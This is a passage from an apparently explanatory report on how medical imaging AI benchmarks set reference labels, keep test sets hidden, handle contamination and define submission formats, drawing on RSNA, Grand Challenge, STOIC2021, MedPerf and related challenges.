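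A kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is conventionally called "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect", but these cut-offs are arbitrary. In the CT-RATE study, the old and new lymphadenopathy labels matched about four times in five, yet their kappa was only 0.309.

### How the RSNA labelled REVEAL-CXR

For REVEAL-CXR, the RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark, Wei and colleagues combined all the methods above except discussion: labels from reports, a panel of readers and a majority vote.

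The 13,735 studies in the starting pool and their reports came from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, an American registry, and none had been public before. GPT-4o read each report and listed the abnormal findings. A smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, then matched those findings to 12 labels that a committee of radiologists and data scientists had chosen. Of the 1,000 studies the team sampled, 300 had one suggested label, 300 had two, 319 had three and 81 had more.

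Seventeen chest radiologists from 10 institutions in four countries checked the labels. Three of them reviewed each study, and no one could review more than 300. They saw the X-ray and the suggested labels but not the original report or each other's answers. For each study they chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and they could note what was wrong.

At least two of the three radiologists chose "Agree All" for 381 studies. The team picked the final 200 from these and split them at random into public and held-back halves. RSNA Benchmarks' *Publications* (2026) describes the set as having "at least three independent confirmations per study", which overstates the agreement required. Three radiologists reviewed every study, but a study needed only two full agreements to qualify. The dataset records whether two or all three radiologists agreed.

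For the other 619 of the 1,000 studies (61.9%), most of the radiologists did not fully accept the suggested labels. The instructions told them to choose "Agree Mostly" when a label was plausible but the finding was faint or open to interpretation. The radiologists did not separate "Agree Mostly" from "Disagree" consistently, so Wei and colleagues merged the two. The 61.9% therefore includes doubtful labels as well as wrong and missing ones, and is not the language models' error rate.

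The kappa for whether to accept the labels in full was 0.622 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.651). This overstates how well the radiologists agreed with one another, because it compares each radiologist with the majority of three, which includes that radiologist's own vote. If all three had flipped coins, each would have differed from the majority only when the other two both gave the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time. Observed agreement would be 75%, chance agreement 50%, and kappa 0.5. A kappa of 0.622 therefore means the three radiologists were probably unanimous on only about half of the 1,000 studies.

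Wei and colleagues also calculated agreement on each finding. If a radiologist had chosen "Agree All", the suggested list counted as that radiologist's answer. Otherwise, GPT-4o revised the list according to the radiologist's note. Some radiologists disagreed without leaving a note, so the team could build a majority list for only 681 studies. Four of the 12 findings show the range of agreement. Rare findings lower Gwet's AC1, another agreement score, less than they lower kappa.

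| Finding | Share of studies with it | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 84.6% | 0.484 | 0.501 |
| Pleural effusion | 45.5% | 0.756 | 0.667 |
| Hiatal hernia | 1.7% | 0.809 | 0.988 |
| Lymphadenopathy | 1.3% | 0.634 | 0.984 |

Airspace opacity is a hazy area where fluid, pus, blood or collapsed lung has replaced air. It is the most common finding and has the lowest kappa. Its AC1 is low too, so the radiologists really did disagree about it. Earlier research had found the same. For lymphadenopathy, much of the gap between kappa and AC1 comes from its rarity, since nearly every imaging study lacks it and radiologists easily agree that it is absent.

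### Why the RSNA used suggested labels, and what it cost

Wei and colleagues wanted to improve on the large public chest X-ray sets, most of which had labels extracted from reports without anyone looking at the images, or labels from only a few radiologists. They expected checking a list to be faster than labelling from scratch, which radiologists had done for earlier RSNA contests. A list also makes it harder to overlook a finding that the reporting radiologist had noticed. They argue that accuracy should not suffer, because three radiologists still verify each study, and that the method would make much larger benchmarks affordable. These expectations are reasonable, but the team did not time the work or compare it with unaided labelling.

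One risk is that readers lean towards the answer suggested to them. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI system to look for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, as the REVEAL-CXR radiologists saw their labels. Others had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, and agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was minimal for findings that threatened the animal's life.

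A model's suggestions may influence people most when the image is unclear. In the knee study, Baltay and colleagues asked 51 high-school students to judge each X-ray, then showed them the answer of a model trained on the dataset's own labels. On the 23 images that the expert panel could not classify as diseased or healthy, the model's answer moved 116 judgements towards the dataset's label and 26 away from it. On the 27 clearer images, it moved 68 towards the label and 33 away. Students are much easier to sway than chest radiologists, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect in REVEAL-CXR.

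The 61.9% shows that the RSNA's radiologists did not simply approve the suggestions. REVEAL-CXR's suggestions were also probably better than an image model's guesses, because they came from another radiologist's report on the same X-ray. The figure does not measure how often all three radiologists missed a finding because it was not on the list. The organisers could measure this by having some radiologists label a sample without suggestions and comparing the results.

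Keeping only the studies that readers agreed on removes the disputed cases, many of which are the ones where a doctor would most want help. Wei and colleagues' filter removed the studies with the most disagreement, even though they defend such disagreement as a sign of how complex real X-rays are and value hard cases for testing models. Some of the 619 rejected studies were not ambiguous, because the radiologists had simply corrected a bad label. The team had majority lists for 681 studies but used only the 381 with accepted suggestions, which apparently left out 300 that had usable corrected answers. As a result, every study in the benchmark is one where at least two radiologists fully accepted the language models' interpretation of the report.

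In the knee study, such a filter changed both the measured agreement among the experts and the apparent value of AI assistance. The expert panel's kappa (a version for more than two readers) was 0.381 on all 50 images and rose to 0.517 once Baltay and colleagues dropped the 23 indeterminate ones, although the readings themselves had not changed. On all 50 images, measured against the dataset's labels, help from the model raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the remaining 27, measured against the panel's labels, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the difference came from excluding images, since the dataset's original labels gave a similar result on the same 27.

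The benchmark lacks normal X-rays because the sampling step admitted only studies with a suggested label. It can still detect when a model reports a collapsed lung in a patient who has only fluid around the lung, but it does not penalise a model for reporting an abnormality in every X-ray. In the sampled studies, a model that reported airspace opacity every time would have been right 85% of the time. To fix this, the organisers would need to add studies with normal reports and have radiologists confirm that the images are normal too.

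### The abdominal trauma scans

The RSNA labelled its 2023 abdominal trauma dataset without giving readers a list of suggestions to accept, and the dataset includes uninjured patients. Rudie, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset*. The hospitals that sent the 4,274 scans used the original reports to mark each patient's injuries. Volunteers from two specialist radiology societies then read the scans that the hospitals had flagged. Each volunteer had to pass at least nine of 12 training cases. Of the 45 who took part, 43 were fully qualified.

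Each volunteer worked on one kind of injury at a time. For the liver, spleen and kidneys, three radiologists graded every flagged scan independently, without seeing the hospital's label for that exam. The standard grading scale runs from I to V, but radiologists often disagree on the exact grade, so the organisers merged the grades into low (I to III) and high (IV and V). The majority decided, and if the three readers split between no injury, low grade and high grade, a member of the organising committee settled the case. The organisers preferred three readers because poor work is hard to notice with only one.

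They used other rules for active bleeding and bowel injuries. An image counted as positive for active bleeding if at least two of three readers marked it. Only two readers checked for bowel injuries, because time and volunteers were short, and a mark from either was enough. Going by the voting table above, this rule should catch more real bowel injuries than a stricter one would, but also produce more false positives.

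The readers had some hints about what the scans showed. They received only scans that a hospital had flagged for a particular injury, and they could dispute the hospital's label if a scan looked normal, so a volunteer could guess that most of the scans contained an injury. For active bleeding, the organisers also asked hospitals to note its location to help the readers focus. Kitamura and colleagues see an advantage in prelabelled batches, since reading mostly positive cases is faster and less error-prone.

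No volunteer re-read the scans that the hospitals had called negative. The organisers reasoned that a hospital with access to the clinical report was a better judge of those scans than a volunteer looking only at the images. That is plausible, but 2,958 of the 4,274 patients had none of the listed injuries, so much of the dataset depends on the original reports. If a hospital's radiologist overlooked a small tear in the liver, a system that correctly finds it will lose marks. The dataset can be used to measure false alarms on uninjured patients, but some apparent false alarms may be real injuries.

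### Pathology and follow-up

Some benchmarks take their answers from evidence outside the image. PI-CAI, a challenge on detecting prostate cancer in MRI scans, used 1,000 test cases from the Netherlands and Norway. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* that the answers came from histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, and from at least three years of follow-up, with a median of five.

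Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 by how aggressive the tissue looks, and radiologists use a separate 1-to-5 scale, PI-RADS, to score how suspicious an MRI looks. According to *Designing UNICORN* (2026), which describes a later benchmark that reuses 400 of the PI-CAI cases, a case is positive if the tissue shows cancer of grade 2 or higher. It is negative if the tissue shows nothing above grade 1, or if the MRI scored 2 or lower and the patient then had at least three years of follow-up.

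When the answers come from pathology, organisers can also measure radiologists' errors. PI-CAI had 62 radiologists read 400 of the cases, and their AUC was 0.86. If a panel of radiologists had set the answers from the same scans, the organisers could not have detected a cancer that the whole panel missed. Pathology also makes the task harder, since a system loses marks for missing a cancer that no one could have seen on the MRI. Radiologists face the same problem, so the comparison with them is still fair.

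The negative answers are less reliable than the positive ones. Doctors often do not biopsy a man whose MRI looks clear, so he has no tissue result. PI-CAI's follow-up partly fixes this, because a cancer that the MRI missed may be found in later years, but slow-growing cancers can go undetected for longer than that. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate MRI study at University College London Hospitals, has an even looser rule. Only a tissue result can make a case positive, but a case without one can count as negative if nobody recorded a lesion, the radiologist's score was below 3, or the report was explicitly negative. If a system found a cancer that the radiologist had missed in one of those patients, it would be counted as a false alarm.

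Follow-up also takes years, so a test set built this way contains old scans. PI-CAI's scans date from 2012 to 2021. Many findings have no tissue test. Surgeons do not biopsy a collapsed lung to confirm it, so a benchmark for that condition has to rely on readers or on a more detailed scan, such as the CT scans that Basar and colleagues used to check their X-rays.

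## How is the test set kept from the people being tested?

Careful test labels are of little use if entrants can see them or work them out before they submit. Organisers can withhold only the test labels, the test labels and images, or the training data as well. *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) sorts challenges into three types according to which steps the organisers carry out themselves.

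| Step | Type One | Type Two | Type Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants submit | A file of outputs | A trained system | The code that trains and runs a system |
| Training the system | Participants | Participants | Organisers |
| Running it on the test images | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Scoring the outputs | Organisers | Organisers | Organisers |

### Type One: participants receive the images

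The RSNA's 2018 pneumonia contest was Type One. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *RSNA launches AI challenge to detect pneumonia on x-rays* (2018), entrants had about seven weeks to train their systems on X-rays that radiologists had annotated. They then had from 18 to 24 October to run the systems on a second set of X-rays without annotations and upload the results to Kaggle. The organisers compared the uploads with the withheld annotations.

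This arrangement stops a developer from choosing favourable cases or training directly on the answers. It is also cheap to run, because entrants use their own computers and the organisers only have to compare files.

But once entrants have the images, organisers cannot tell how they produced their outputs. *grand-challenge.org* (van Ginneken, Venkadesh and Saha, 2022), a set of slides from the team behind Grand Challenge, lists a common complaint from organisers that participants have a radiologist label the test data. At two minutes a case, a radiologist could label the median test set in the Reinke survey in under four hours. If a system got 80 of 100 cases right and the radiologist corrected half of its mistakes, it would score 90%. The RSNA's one-week window made this harder, but a radiologist can still read several hundred X-rays in a week.

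Entrants can also tune a system to the test images without labelling any by hand. They might notice that the images are darker than the training images and adjust for it, or retrain the system on its own most confident answers on the test images. A contest's rules may allow this, but the score is then for a system adapted to those patients, which may do worse on new ones. In the pneumonia contest, the X-rays came from a public NIH collection, so only the new annotations were secret. An entrant who matched a test image to the original could look up anything the NIH had published about it.

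A file of outputs also doesn't help a doctor who wants to use the winning system. Van Ginneken and his colleagues write that organisers get emails from researchers and clinicians asking for the top algorithms. The developers don't reply to these requests, and some of their released code does not compile.

### Type Two: organisers run the system on hidden images

In a Type Two challenge, participants submit their trained system in a container, and the organisers run it on images that no participant has seen. Participants therefore cannot label the test cases by hand or adjust the system to how the images look. The organisers also have a working program they can run again later. Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, point out that organisers can test the same systems on newly collected data after a challenge has closed, or combine several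 systems into one.

Some challenges use result submission for practice and algorithm submission for the ranking. *The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge* (Dorent, Rigolo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which entrants had to align MRI scans taken before brain tumour surgery with an ultrasound taken after the tumour was removed. The brain shifts during the operation, so the earlier scans no longer match its position. Entrants could upload predictions for five practice cases many times, but they could submit a container holding their algorithm only once. The organisers would run it on ten cases, which they kept private to reduce the risk of cheating. They also planned to run the entrants' systems on the practice cases and compare the outputs with the uploaded predictions, to detect any that the system had not produced.

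Hiding ten cases does not make them representative, however, and all the ultrasound scans came from one operating suite in Boston.

Algorithm submission costs organisers more than result submission and takes participants more work. Grand Challenge charges organisers a base fee of €6,000, and they must estimate the computing and storage their challenge will need. Participants have to package their software in a container so that it runs on a computer they don't control, and Ellrott and colleagues warned that this extra work might put some off. Grand Challenge nevertheless requires every challenge to have at least one leaderboard based on containers. It is phasing out result submission and makes exceptions only when a system cannot go into a container or needs someone to operate it.

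Even when the test images are hidden, organisers don't know what data a participant used for training. Participants also learn a little about the test set from every score they receive, so organisers usually limit how often they can submit.

### Following a submission through Grand Challenge

Before any submissions arrive, the organisers upload the test images to a private archive and put the answers in a separate container with the program that computes the scores. Van Ginneken and his colleagues tell organisers never to put the answers in the archive, because participants' algorithms can read everything there.

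A participant first builds the container. One challenge hosted on Grand Challenge, on outlining the aorta (the body's main artery), provides a template in which participants need to change only one file. The participant then uploads the container and states what hardware it needs, within the organisers' limits.

The next stage is a trial phase on a few cases. Grand Challenge's *Create Your Own Challenge*, a guide for organisers, strongly recommends one because most participants need several attempts before a submission works. The trial images and outputs are usually open so that participants can find their errors, and the trial ranking is not meaningful. The guide advises organisers to include the cases that need the most memory or computing time, since a container that handles those is unlikely to crash in the final phase. The aorta challenge allowed up to five trial submissions.

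In the final phase, which often allows each team a single submission, the platform runs the container on the full hidden set. The container has no internet access, to prevent it from sending the test images to its author. By default, participants do not see the logs (the text a program prints while it runs), because a program could print the contents of an image there and its author could rebuild the image. As a result, a team whose container crashes on a hidden scan may not find out why.

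The platform restarts the algorithm for each image, so a model that takes 30 seconds to load spends more than eight hours loading per submission on a test set of 1,000 images. Organisers with many small images can save money by stacking them into batches, but running each image separately prevents the algorithm from adapting to the test set as a whole.

The scoring container then compares the outputs with the answers, and the platform posts the result on the leaderboard automatically. This removes one opportunity for error or favouritism, although the organisers still write the scoring program. They can see the logs and outputs, but not the algorithm's code unless the participant shares it.

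### Type Three: organisers also train the system

In a Type Three challenge, participants submit their training code, and the organisers run it on training data that the participants never see. This helps developers who lack training data of their own. Boulogne and colleagues tried this in STOIC2021, where systems had to predict from a CT scan whether a patient with COVID-19 would die or need a breathing tube within a month. The scans came from a study of 10,735 patients, and the organisers released only 2,000 of the scans.

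The challenge began as an ordinary Type Two contest. Teams trained on the 2,000 public scans and submitted containers, which the organisers tested on 200 hidden scans. Each team then had one attempt on 800 other hidden scans, so that nobody could qualify by tuning a system to the first 200. Twenty teams made that attempt, and the organisers invited ten to the final.

Eight finalists sent in training code. The organisers ran it on 9,724 scans, 7,724 of which no participant had seen, and tested the resulting systems on 1,000 more. Three programs finished training on the first attempt. The organisers sent the other teams their error messages, after checking that these revealed no patient data and did not indicate how well the system was performing. Teams could then test their code on the public scans and receive complete logs. They were not allowed to change their methods. Three of the five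 fixed their programs, and the organisers ranked six systems.

The winning system had an AUC of 0.815, and all six systems did better than the versions their teams had trained on public data. At least four teams had also changed their methods between the two phases, so the extra scans may not explain all of the improvement. But one team, simon.j, improved without changing its method, which suggests the extra data did help.

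The released code is arguably more useful than the ranking. The organisers trained all six systems without the teams' intervention, so the code doesn't run only on the teams' own computers, and a hospital could probably train the systems on its own scans.

The main cost of a Type Three challenge is computing. Each finalist could use two powerful graphics processors for up to 120 hours, so one round for eight teams could take 1,920 processor-hours, which Amazon paid for. One team had planned to combine three models, cut this to one to fit the time and hardware limits, and still did not finish. A team with a better but slower method could also lose because of these limits.

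Even here the organisers did not control all the training data, because the winning team had first trained its model on ordinary photographs and other public CT collections. The test scans also came from the same study as the training scans, and Boulogne and colleagues had no public dataset from elsewhere to check the predictions on.

### Sending the algorithm to the data

Some data owners will not give participants any images, even for training. The main dataset of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, which ran from 2016 to 2017, came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, and held 640,000 images that the organisers were not allowed to distribute. Participants instead sent containers to a secure cloud, where the organisers trained and tested the systems. This made it a Type Three challenge, several years before STOIC2021.

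The organisers had to let participants know whether training was working without letting them extract patient data. They returned logs during the contest, according to answers given to participants on Synapse, the platform that hosted it. They did not return the trained models, which can retain details of the images they learned from. Ellrott and colleagues describe strict limits on the size of the logs and careful checks of their contents.

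In Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, the best system had an AUC of about 0.86 on held-back American mammograms. The organisers then ran the top 20 systems on Swedish mammograms that nobody had used for training. The same system came first with an AUC of 0.903, and the systems ranked in nearly the same order in both countries.

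The systems did much worse at the University of California, Los Angeles, despite this seemingly strong evidence that they would work elsewhere. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* tested them on that hospital system's more diverse patients. With thresholds set to match the radiologists' specificity of 93%, the individual systems found between 40% and 53% of cancers, while the radiologists found 83%. The women in the American and Swedish test sets were mostly white. The secure cloud had kept the test data hidden, but it could not make up for patients missing from both datasets.

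DREAM gathered its data in a central cloud, which still requires each hospital to hand over its images. MedPerf leaves them where they are. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how a benchmark works:

1. A committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, defines the task. It submits three containers: one prepares the data, one holds an example model, and one computes the scores. A MedPerf administrator must approve the benchmark.
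2. Developers submit their models in containers. MedPerf checks that each one runs, and the committee approves it.
3. Each hospital prepares and labels its own data with the benchmark's software and registers a description of it.
4. The hospital downloads the models, runs them on its own computers and reviews the scores.
5. If the hospital approves, it uploads the scores. The images never leave.

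Scores reveal far less about patients than images do, and less than the updates hospitals exchange when they train a model jointly (federated learning). MedPerf's containers can run without a network connection, so a hospital can check exactly what it is about to send.

At step 5, a hospital can decline to upload a poor result. An organisation that owns both data and a model in the same benchmark would have a reason to withhold results that make its model look bad. A committee could guard against this by publishing how many hospitals ran each model and how many reported results.

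The largest test of this approach so far is the brain tumour challenge mentioned earlier, in which 41 models went to 32 institutions. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took a manageable 86 hours on one graphics processor. Coordinating the work was much harder. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes weeks of setting up software by email and video call. Hospitals had different graphics processors, and some models would not run on them. Five institutions ran only some of the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking.

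The organisers also found it hard to check the reference outlines. After the challenge, 16 of the institutions could share theirs, covering 1,201 patients, and an organiser found major errors in 125 of these cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, and some scans were duplicates. Removing the 125 cases did not significantly change the results. Nobody could inspect the outlines at the other institutions, which is a disadvantage of leaving the data where they are. A partial remedy is to run a good model at each site and first check the cases where it disagrees most with the reference. The 20% of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the errors.

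Keeping test data secret also makes failures hard to explain. Mitchell reports that one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. To find out why, researchers would need the images, or at least details of the patients and scanners, but hospitals often cannot share these.

MedPerf leaves much of the work to hospitals. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares MedPerf with other systems for research across hospitals, notes that each site must run the benchmark itself and that outside researchers cannot explore the sites' data. MLCommons has since added a browser interface to make benchmarks easier to set up.

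### India's BODH platform

India launched the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI (BODH), a national platform for testing health AI, on 17 February 2026, according to Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026). The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur built it with the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme and digital health records. In the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), the government says the platform is meant to test AI tools before large-scale use.

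IIT Kanpur (2026) describes a pilot of what appears to be BODH, though not by that name, at a five-day hackathon in January. Participants built models to estimate bone age and to detect cataracts and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The platform scored the models against "Golden Datasets", and the most accurate won. The platform was already running at the National Health Authority, and the Indian Council of Medical Research was trying it out.

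Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* reports that IIT Kanpur's director, Manindra Agrawal, described BODH as a place where developers train models on site without seeing raw patient data. Only the refined model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, leave the site. That would make BODH closer to STOIC2021 than to MedPerf, and riskier for patients' privacy than a service that releases only scores. Ang's *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* reports that an earlier agreement also planned a safeguard against statistical dredging, which means trying many analyses until one looks good by chance. A hidden test set is vulnerable to this if developers can submit as often as they like.

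The government's note and IIT Kanpur's account contain no details of who labelled the Golden Datasets, how many cases they hold or which hospitals supplied them. Without these details, a hospital cannot judge what a good BODH score means. In May, the head of the National Health Authority said the platform would evaluate models on diverse Indian datasets before they are used across the population, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026).

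### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test cases or their answers are in a system's training data. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of questions about new X-rays, but 30% of the test cases were in its training data and it has memorized their answers. It will score 100% on those cases and 70% on the rest, or 79% overall. The score alone can't distinguish it from an uncontaminated model that correctly answers 79% of questions about new X-rays.

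Test cases can end up in a model's training data through cheating, but this can also easily happen by accident. Organisers often publish a challenge's data after it ends, and other researchers copy the files into larger collections, so a developer may train on test cases without knowing it. The risk is especially high for general-purpose vision-language models, because their developers gather training data from very large parts of the internet. If such a model scores well on the RSNA's 2018 pneumonia images, the score is weak evidence of its ability, because those images have been public ever since.

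A model that has trained on the test images, even without their answers, may handle them better than images from new patients, for example if it learned to fill in missing parts of them. Hidden test sets prevent contamination from both images and answers as long as the images have never been public. STOIC2021's winning team could use other CT collections freely because the organisers had kept all the hidden scans on the platform from the start.

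Organisers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and hidden cases. The RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark allows this because half its cases are public and half are held back. A model that does much better on the public half has probably seen it. But with 100 studies in each half, the gap for a model that gets 70% right would have to be about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the nine-point gap in the example above could go undetected.

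### Models that run only on the developer's computers

Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not usually hand over their leading models. A customer sends an image and a question over the internet, and the model runs on the company's computers and returns an answer. To test such a model on a hidden set, organisers have to send the hidden images to the developer.

The developer then has the test images but not their labels. It cannot easily have radiologists label them before its model answers, because it does not know which requests are tests and the model answers within seconds or minutes. But if the company keeps the images, it can label them or train on them, and the next version of its model may score higher on later tests for that reason alone. Testing models from five companies gives the images to all five. Organisers also lose the ability to repeat the test, since a company can change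 or withdraw a model at any time.

On Grand Challenge, a container that calls such a model would fail because it has no internet access. An organiser could ask for the exception for systems that cannot go into a container, but participants would then be back to submitting output files.

Karargyris and colleagues planned to let MedPerf test models hosted by companies through a container that passes each image to the company's service. They suggest using services that guarantee compliance with privacy laws, such as Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models. Such guarantees protect patients more than the test, because a company could obey privacy law and still keep a benchmark's cases. American health privacy rules, for example, do not cover properly anonymised images. Organisers therefore need separate promises that the company will not store the images or train on them.

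Imaging benchmarks have no common rule for keeping test sets from the people being tested. For AI testing in general, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, name contracts and "zero-logging" arrangements, under which the company being tested keeps no record of the questions, as the two usual safeguards. Both depend on trust, because organisers cannot inspect the company's computers to see whether it has kept anything.

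Isaac and his colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a technical alternative, which Google piloted in August 2026 with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and two other organisations. They ran a Gemini Flash Lite model in an isolated computing environment and tested it on questions Google could not see, without giving the testers access to the model's weights. Before either side hands anything over, the hardware gives it cryptographic proof of what is running. The secure version of MedPerf uses the same Google service, so an imaging benchmark could in principle test a commercial vision-language model this way.

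The pilot used one of Google's smaller models and did not involve medical images. A company would have to agree to put its model into the environment, and those with the most valuable models have the most to lose if the protection fails. Google also both owned the model and provided the cloud on which the test ran. The cryptographic proof reduces how much testers have to trust Google, but they still have to trust the hardware and software that produce it.

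## What must a submission contain?

Whether participants upload a file of outputs or a container, a scoring program compares the system's answers with the reference standard, so every system must answer in the same form. Suppose one system outputs "possible small tear in the spleen", another gives an injury score of 0.6 and a third shades part of the scan. All three may have detected the same injury, but a program cannot rank them until the organisers decide what form an answer must take.

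The required contents of a submission also determine which clinical question the benchmark tests. A Hugging Face copy of the blank results file for the RSNA's 2023 abdominal trauma contest, *sample_submission.csv*, has one row per patient and 13 columns of probabilities. Two columns cover the bowel (healthy or injured), two cover active bleeding, and the liver, spleen and kidneys have three each (healthy, low-grade injury, high-grade injury). Entrants did not have to report where in the liver a tear was or which kidney was injured. A surgeon would want to know both, but identifying them would not have raised a system's score.

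### What each answer is about

An answer can refer to a single image, a whole exam, one breast, a patient or one lesion. Suppose a patient has three brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and a system finds only the largest. The system is right if each answer refers to a patient, but it has found only one of three if each answer refers to a lesion.

Entrants in the RSNA's 2025 contest on brain aneurysms had to estimate, for each series (one set of images from a scan), the probability of an aneurysm anywhere and in each of 13 locations. *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset* (Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,509 series from 3,848 patients, and the patients with aneurysms had 1.8 each on average. Because entrants gave only one probability per location, two aneurysms in the same location counted as one.

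The organisers kept all of a patient's exams in either the training set or one of the test sets. One entrant's paper, *Intracranial Aneurysm Classification and Segmentation via Tri-Axial ROI and Multi-Task Learning* (2026), describes splitting the training data at random by series for the team's own checks. Because some patients have several series, the same patient could appear on both sides of that split, which could make the internal results look too good.

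ODELIA2025, a breast MRI challenge, asked for the left and right breast to be classified separately as normal, benign lesion or malignant lesion. A breast with both kinds of lesion counted as malignant, according to *ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025*. This rule suits a doctor deciding whether a woman needs cancer treatment, but the answer doesn't record the benign lesion.

### A results file and its errors

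Each answer needs an identifier that matches it to its case. Here is an invented results file for a test set of five abdominal CT exams, numbered CT-001 to CT-005.

| exam_id | appendicitis | diverticulitis | pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-001 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| CT-002 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| CT-004 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| CT-005 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The file has no row for CT-003, and 1.70 is not a valid probability. If the scoring program matched rows by order instead of by identifier, it would also compare the CT-004 answers with the CT-003 reference.

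If a submission is missing an exam, the checker can reject the whole file, fill in a default answer, or leave that exam out of the score. Leaving it out could let a system raise its score by skipping difficult cases. For example, a system that gets 80 of 100 exams right would rise from 80% to 89% by omitting ten that it would have got wrong.

If a file gives 1.70 as the probability of diverticulitis, the checker can reject the file or replace the value. Replacing it requires a guess about what went wrong. The participant may have entered a percentage (1.7%), misplaced a decimal point (0.17) or forgotten to convert the system's raw score into a probability. If the checker lowered every value above 1 to 1, it would record diverticulitis as certain, even though the system may have given a probability of only 1.7%.

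Some scoring programs reject invalid submissions. MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of how well AI agents do in Kaggle competitions, includes a rewritten scoring program for the RSNA's 2022 contest on neck fractures that rejects files with a missing column, a blank, a value outside 0 to 1 or identifiers that differ from those in the answer file. evalutils, a software library for writing such programs, has ready-made checks for column names, the number of cases and duplicate images.

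Rejection works well when participants can correct the file and try again. It is harsher in a final phase with one attempt, where a team could lose its place over a single failure. TrackRAD2025, a challenge on following a moving tumour through a series of MRI frames, instead assigned the worst possible values. A system that returned nothing for a frame got zero for overlap with the tumour and a distance error equal to the full width of the image. In *Notes on empty predicted masks*, tom-julius (2025), one of the organisers, recommended that participants avoid this by repeating the previous frame's outline whenever the system found nothing. Repeating the outline makes sense for the score, but it hides the moments when the system has lost the tumour. During radiotherapy, a blank might be safer, because the staff or the machine could pause the beam.

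### Probabilities or yes and no

When a submission contains probabilities, organisers can calculate an AUC and see how the system would perform at any operating point. Yes-or-no answers show performance only at the operating point the participant chose, but they also test that choice, which matters in a hospital because the software must either raise an alarm or not.

The planned abdominal CT benchmark needs both probabilities and definite answers. Its main score and one of its secondary scores require probabilities. RSNA Benchmarks' *CT Abdomen* also lists the F1 score, which requires yes-or-no answers, and a test of whether the model picks the right main diagnosis. Participants could send only ten probabilities per exam, but the organisers would then have to set the thresholds themselves and treat the highest probability as the main diagnosis. For a patient with both gallstones and pancreatitis,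 the highest probability may not belong to the more urgent condition. RSNA plans to publish submission guidelines once a benchmark is released.

Organisers must also decide whether the probabilities have to add up to 1. They should if the classes exclude one another, as in ODELIA2025, but not if a patient can have several diseases. The sample answer in ODELIA2025's *Output Format* has scores of 0.987, 0.020 and 0.001 for the left breast, which add up to 1.008. A checker could reject this answer or divide each score by the total, which would change 0.987 to 0.979.

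### Outlines and positions

A system that outlines a tumour usually returns a mask, an image in which a number at each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) shows what is there. HECKTOR 2026's *Submission Instructions*, for a challenge on head and neck cancer, require one mask per patient, with 1 for the main tumour, 2 for affected lymph nodes and 0 for everything else. The mask must have the same resolution as the original CT scan, and the correct spacing (the distance between neighbouring voxels) and origin (the position of the first voxel).

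An error in the voxel spacing or origin can ruin an otherwise accurate mask. A mask of 1,000 voxels represents a tumour of one millilitre if the voxels are 1 mm apart in every direction, but only an eighth of that if they are 0.5 mm apart. If the origin is wrong by 2 cm, a perfect outline of a 1 cm tumour will not overlap the tumour itself. These mistakes are easy to make because many systems resize a scan before analysing it and must convert the mask back afterwards.

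Some of these mistakes produce no error message. DoseRAD2026 is a challenge on calculating how much radiation each part of the body receives during radiotherapy. Its *Submission Instructions* warn that SimpleITK, a common program for handling medical images, misreads a stack of several dose maps if a participant saves it in the most obvious way. The file looks normal, but the data are in the wrong places.

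A checker can also reject a correct file. In one Grand Challenge contest, entrants submitted a table that described an ellipse on each image by its centre and half-widths in millimetres and its angle in radians. In *Problem in submission* (sumaiyasultanadolaa, 2025), a participant received an error about extra columns, which turned out to contain the platform's own description of the file. Another participant, in *Metadata Being Added to CSV During Upload*, had the same error and concluded that the platform had added the text during the upload. The column check would not have caught an angle given in degrees, but the entrant would have lost marks for a badly drawn ellipse.

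### What goes into and out of a container

On Grand Challenge, the platform hands each case to the participant's container and collects the answer. Grand Challenge's *Build and Test the Algorithm Container* sets out the steps:

1. The container starts and loads the model.
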